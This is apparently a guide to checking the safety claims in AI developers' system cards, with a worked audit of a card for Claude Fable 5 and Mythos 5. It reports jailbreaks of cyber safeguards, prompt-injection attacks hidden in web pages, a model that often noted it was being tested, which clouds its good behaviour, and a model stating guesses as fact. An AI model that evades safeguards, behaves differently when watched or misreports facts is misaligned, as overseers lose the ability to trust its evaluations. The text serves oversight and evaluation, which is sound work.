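1. List the main safety claims. Copy them word for word from the summary and the launch announcement, and keep those that someone might act on. Five to eight are usually enough. Note whether each one depends on a capability test, a behaviour test or a safeguard test, because these need different conditions.

2. Trace each claim to its tests. For each test, find the version of the model, the safeguards that were running, the dates and the elicitation. Footnotes, captions and the changelog are good places to look. Searching for "snapshot", "near-final", "helpful-only", "ongoing" and "plan to" finds many of the exceptions quickly. If an outside tester has published a report, read that too, because the developer chooses which parts to quote.

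3. Draw a timeline. Mark when each test began and ended, when the developer changed the model or its safeguards, and when it released the system. Include changes after the release.

4. Give each claim one of the four marks in the table below.

5. Write down the fact that would change the mark, and ask the developer or the tester for it.

| Mark | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Supported | The tests cover the whole claim, and the conditions it needs were in place |
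| Partly supported | The tests support a narrower claim, or the full claim depends on a plausible assumption that nobody checked |
| Unsupported | The tests covered a different system or question, or their results point the other way |
| Impossible to tell | The developer has not published the facts that would settle it |

A reader should mark a claim "partly supported" only if they can write out the narrower claim that the tests do support, not just because they are unsure. If they can't think of one, another mark is probably right.

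### Signs of trouble

"Early snapshot" means that testers had a version from before the end of training. Among the examples miclchen lists, UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before the model's launch in September 2025, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A low score from such a version needs a safety buffer or a comparison with the release version. A developer who calls the tested version "near-final" or "representative" is also claiming that its differences from the release version did not matter. Readers should look for the comparison that supports this claim, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's o1 checkpoint.

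If a report omits dates, readers cannot tell whether a fix came before or after a test. Vague or conflicting durations also make the timeline unclear. In 2024, Google reported that outside testers had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but the published sentences do not make clear whether it was.

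If a deadline stopped the test, the tester may call the results "interim" or "preliminary", or say that a better assessment would need more time. A low score then shows only what the model had done by the deadline.

Developers often fix a problem after the last test, and report the fix with a phrase such as "in response, we updated". A later test has to show that the fix worked in the product people use. In the clearest example so far, OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards and AISI could not verify the final version.

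A conclusion can also be broader than its tests. The easiest way to notice this is to compare what the summary describes with what the testers tested. The summary might describe a public product when they tested the underlying model, or cyberattacks in general when they asked single questions.

Counting these signs is a poor way to compare companies. A careful developer discloses more exceptions, so its report will contain more of these signs than a short one that gives no details.

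### How long outside testers had

The table takes its testing periods from miclchen's list, which quotes a source for each one, and converts them into weekdays.

| Model and tester | Documented testing | Weekdays, at most | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | Three weeks, after a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 | About 15 | 7 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | Two weeks, after a first checkpoint on 4 November 2025 | About 10 | November 2025 |
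| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | Eight days from 13 November 2025 | 6 | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 | 23 April 2026 |

None of these tests lasted the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint 20 weekdays before the release, but it had shared its preliminary results by the 17th of those days, and it is unclear whether its access continued until the release. The list includes only tests with published durations, so these cases may not be typical.

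The code's figure is a guide, and some narrow tests need less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls it a requirement, but the sentence miclchen quotes from the code only calls the period appropriate. A reader who finds a shorter test should therefore ask what the testers had to leave out.

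### Why access time is not working time

Testers lose part of an access period to connecting the model to their software, fixing whatever fails and writing up the results. They may have to start again if the developer sends a new checkpoint partway through. Axios reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

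An invented example shows how much a usage limit matters. Suppose a tester wants ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, each attempt uses two million tokens, and the developer allows ten million tokens an hour:

time needed = (100 × 10 × 2 million) ÷ 10 million per hour = 200 hours ≈ 8.3 days

If the software runs day and night without a fault and two testers share the usage limit equally, each needs 16.7 days to complete the planned attempts. A tester with eight days of access could complete less than half of them. A report should therefore state the usage limit and the number of completed attempts as well as the dates.

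Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build scaffolds or repeat tests that failed. With longer access, they can do this work and run enough repeats for reliable statistics. Their argument depends on the number of testers staying the same. A larger team could make up for some of the lost time, but it could not shorten a task that takes the model several days.

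Longer access also means that the developer's staff have to oversee the testers for longer, and the launch may have to wait. Charnock and colleagues add that the security measures needed for outside access take up the time of staff with relevant experience, who may already be busy. Developers can save some of this time by following a common standard, which shortens negotiations, and by appointing one person to deal with the testers.

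The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the testers end up evaluating the wrong version. To avoid this, developers can give testers an early checkpoint for the slow work of building and debugging tests, then leave several days to repeat the tests on the release version.

If a developer can't give testers more time, it can offer deeper access or more information instead. For example, testers who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word need fewer samples to get a precise result. But this only partly makes up for a short testing period, because testers need time to use the added access and information. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend describing the depth of access, the information and the time separately, and a reader can record all three in step 2.

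### Reporting an unfinished test

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Even if Apollo had kept access until the day before release, it would have had only eight weekdays with the second checkpoint. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing period was shorter than the dates suggest.

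The model often wrote that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo had no time to develop the experiments it needed. Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo had decided against a formal assessment "at this stage".

This is a good way to report an unfinished test. If Anthropic had simply listed Apollo among the organisations that tested the model, readers might have assumed that the model passed Apollo's test. Any claim that depends on Apollo's approval is unsupported, but Apollo did not report that the model was unsafe either.

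A tester that declines to give a verdict should still report a danger. In an unfinished report, the tester should therefore describe any harmful behaviour it saw, list the tests it did and did not complete, and say whether anyone will finish the rest.

Testers may find it awkward to say they ran out of time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, because the companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily. This is another reason to read the tester's full report, not only the part the developer quotes.

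### The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's system card of 9 June 2026 covers two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and is available to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 is available to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in certain high-risk fields, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

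Anthropic states near the beginning that, unless otherwise specified, every evaluation used the final version of one of the two models. This rule is helpful, but the reader has to find the exceptions. The timeline includes the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the release | Biology and chemistry experts test an earlier version without refusals; UK AISI tests the hacking ability of early checkpoints; METR tests a pre-release snapshot |
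| Early June | Anthropic tests Fable 5 with a near-final system prompt (the standing instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model) |
| 5 June | A public contest to break the cyber safeguards has received about 100,000 attempts |
| 9 June | Anthropic publishes the card; UK AISI is still testing Fable 5's cyber safeguards |
| 11 June | Anthropic revises the card after changing the safeguards that restrict work on frontier AI models |
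| 25 June | Anthropic corrects the card again |
| 1 September | Anthropic publishes a card for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

In the quoted statement, METR does not say when it tested the model or for how long, so the test's position on the timeline cannot be more precise.

The next table shows one way to mark seven claims. The first six are close to Anthropic's own, and the last is one that a hurried reader might infer from the results.

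| Claim | Mark | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 can develop working attacks on software | Supported | It did so in 221 of 250 trials on flaws in the Firefox browser |
| Mythos 5 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons | Partly supported | Much of the reassuring evidence comes from an earlier version |
| Mythos 5 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers | Partly supported | Staff found clear weaknesses, but METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities |
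| AI has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress | Impossible to tell | Anthropic has published only some of its internal measurements |
| Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely difficult to break | Partly supported | UK AISI had not finished, and several other testers used a different model |
| Fable 5 is about as well aligned as Mythos 5 | Partly supported | Most of the alignment tests did not use Fable 5 |
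| Attacks hidden in web pages no longer work on Anthropic's browser tools | Unsupported | The safeguards that stopped every attack were not yet in use |

The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so it does not show that Mythos 5 could break into an ordinary user's computer. It still supports the narrower claim in the table.

### Biological weapons and automated research

Anthropic tested biological and chemical risks with several versions of the model. Expert red-teamers and the participants in two trials used an earlier version that did not refuse requests. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly compare this version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Three pages later, it calls the earlier version "representative". A reader who saw only the later passage would not know that Anthropic expected this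 similarity but had not directly compared the two versions.

The most worrying result came from the final version. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, which suggests that the model can sometimes make up for missing expertise.

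Anthropic still judged the model to be below its threshold, largely because it rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgment. The company says this decision was much less clear than for earlier models. A short comparison of the two versions on the same biology tasks would strengthen the claim. The gap matters less for Fable 5, whose classifiers restrict advanced biology whatever the model can do, but those classifiers would not protect against someone who stole the weights.

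The claim about automated research relies mainly on Anthropic's own experience. Its staff used the model extensively, and a review of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In the summary, Anthropic describes METR's testing as consistent with its conclusion. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR added that it would need more time, evaluations and information for a more confident assessment. It also relied partly on evidence from Anthropic, so its agreement is not entirely independent.

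### Fable 5's safeguards

UK AISI attacked the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but not to complete a long task reliably. Anthropic expected its classifiers to hold for several days against top experts. They did so only if answering a single question doesn't count as failing.

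AISI called these results interim and warned that the time it needed does not measure how strong the safeguards are, because it first had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Comparing the hours therefore does not show whether Fable 5's safeguards are weaker or stronger than GPT-5.5's.

The largest figure in this part of the card, about 100,000 attempts, comes from attacks on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Those attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks, but no universal jailbreak. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received about 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic notes that the two sets of safeguards are not identical, because one part reads the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model. It also acknowledges that participants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, as some real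 attackers could.

Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the launch version of Fable 5, which complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn questions. This result doesn't extend to new jailbreaks, since AISI succeeded with one. Together, the tests support the claim that breaking the safeguards takes skill and persistence. A reader would need AISI's final results to judge the stronger claim in the summary.

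Anthropic hid malicious instructions in web pages across 129 simulated browsing tasks and made ten attempts at each. With the safeguards then in use, 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded. Anthropic then updated the safeguards, and no attack succeeded against the new version. However, the company was still planning to deploy that version when it published the card, so the 0% figure did not apply to the product then in use. The figure also came from the same scenarios that had exposed the weakness, so new attacks designed against the update might do better.

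### One model's results for another product

In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's level of alignment "will be similar" to Mythos 5's because the two share an underlying model. This is a reasonable inference, but most of the alignment testing used Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards include a classifier that can pass a request to Opus 4.8, which then answers instead. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic accounts for this by describing Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Those two models performed about equally well on most alignment measures, so the mixture probably does too. A limited test with the safeguards running also found Fable 5 generally less vulnerable to misuse than Anthropic's recent public models.

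The same problem arises within a single product when results depend on the system prompt. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 96% of the time with the claude.ai prompt, but only 58% of the time without it. Both figures are imprecise because there were few conversations, with margins of 6 and 14 percentage points respectively. Anthropic's claim that the prompt largely dealt with these problems is therefore plausible for claude.ai, if the launch prompt kept the tested changes. A company that builds its own service on Fable 5 does not get that prompt automatically and would have to write and test similar instructions.

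### Corrections after publication

On 11 June, Anthropic replaced its description of the safeguards for frontier AI development because flagged requests now went to an Opus model. The copy from 9 June was therefore out of date. The change did not affect the cyber safeguards AISI was testing, so it was no reason to discard AISI's results.

One of the corrections on 25 June concerned BenchCAD, a capability benchmark that Anthropic lists among its tests of image understanding. Anthropic had described a grading change that it had not yet applied to the runs whose scores it published. No safety claim depended on these scores, but the same mistake in a safety test could be serious because readers would believe that a stricter grader had produced the result.

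Anthropic also corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. For 16 days, the summary had described the risk as slightly higher than Anthropic intended. A summary that understated the risk would have been more troubling, which is a reason to compare the summary with the section behind it.

Some corrections justify greater confidence. Anthropic discovered that it had run an older test on different types of processor. The test measures how much a model can speed up the training of another model. Anthropic reran it for ten models on a single type of processor, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 59%. Anthropic no longer used this test to rule out dangerous abilities, but it published the old and new scores together, so readers can see how much the fault mattered.

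### What an auditor could check

Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the BenchCAD mistake, because it concerned Anthropic's internal version of the grading program. An auditor with access to the logs could have compared the program's change history with the dates of the runs. The same logs would answer other questions that a published report usually leaves to trust:

- Did the tested model and safeguards match the ones at launch? The auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the model files and settings.
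- How much did the outside testers really do? Records of their requests would show when they started, how many attempts they completed and how often they reached a usage limit.
- Did the developer leave out any results? A list of every run, including those that staff stopped or discarded, would show how many checkpoints they tested before choosing one.
- Did the results influence the decision? The auditor could check whether managers approved the release before or after the last important test finished.

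To check the claim about the pace of Anthropic's research, the auditor would also need the unpublished measurements and an explanation of how staff produced them.

In an unusual internal review, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many of its Slack channels and asked it whether a nearly final draft of the alignment section was fair. The model wrote that the section was fair but did not describe every problem fixed during development, and that commercial secrecy limited some details. It also mistakenly wrote as if it were reviewing itself instead of Mythos 5. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable but slightly too positive, given the concerns the model had listed.

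A review like this can find differences between a report and what staff said to one another. It is not independent, because the developer built the reviewer and chose what it could see. Also, a mistake that no employee had noticed would probably not appear in the Slack channels.

Even complete logs cover only the tests that someone ran. An auditor could confirm that Apollo never ran the experiments it wanted for Opus 4.6, but still wouldn't know what the results would have been.
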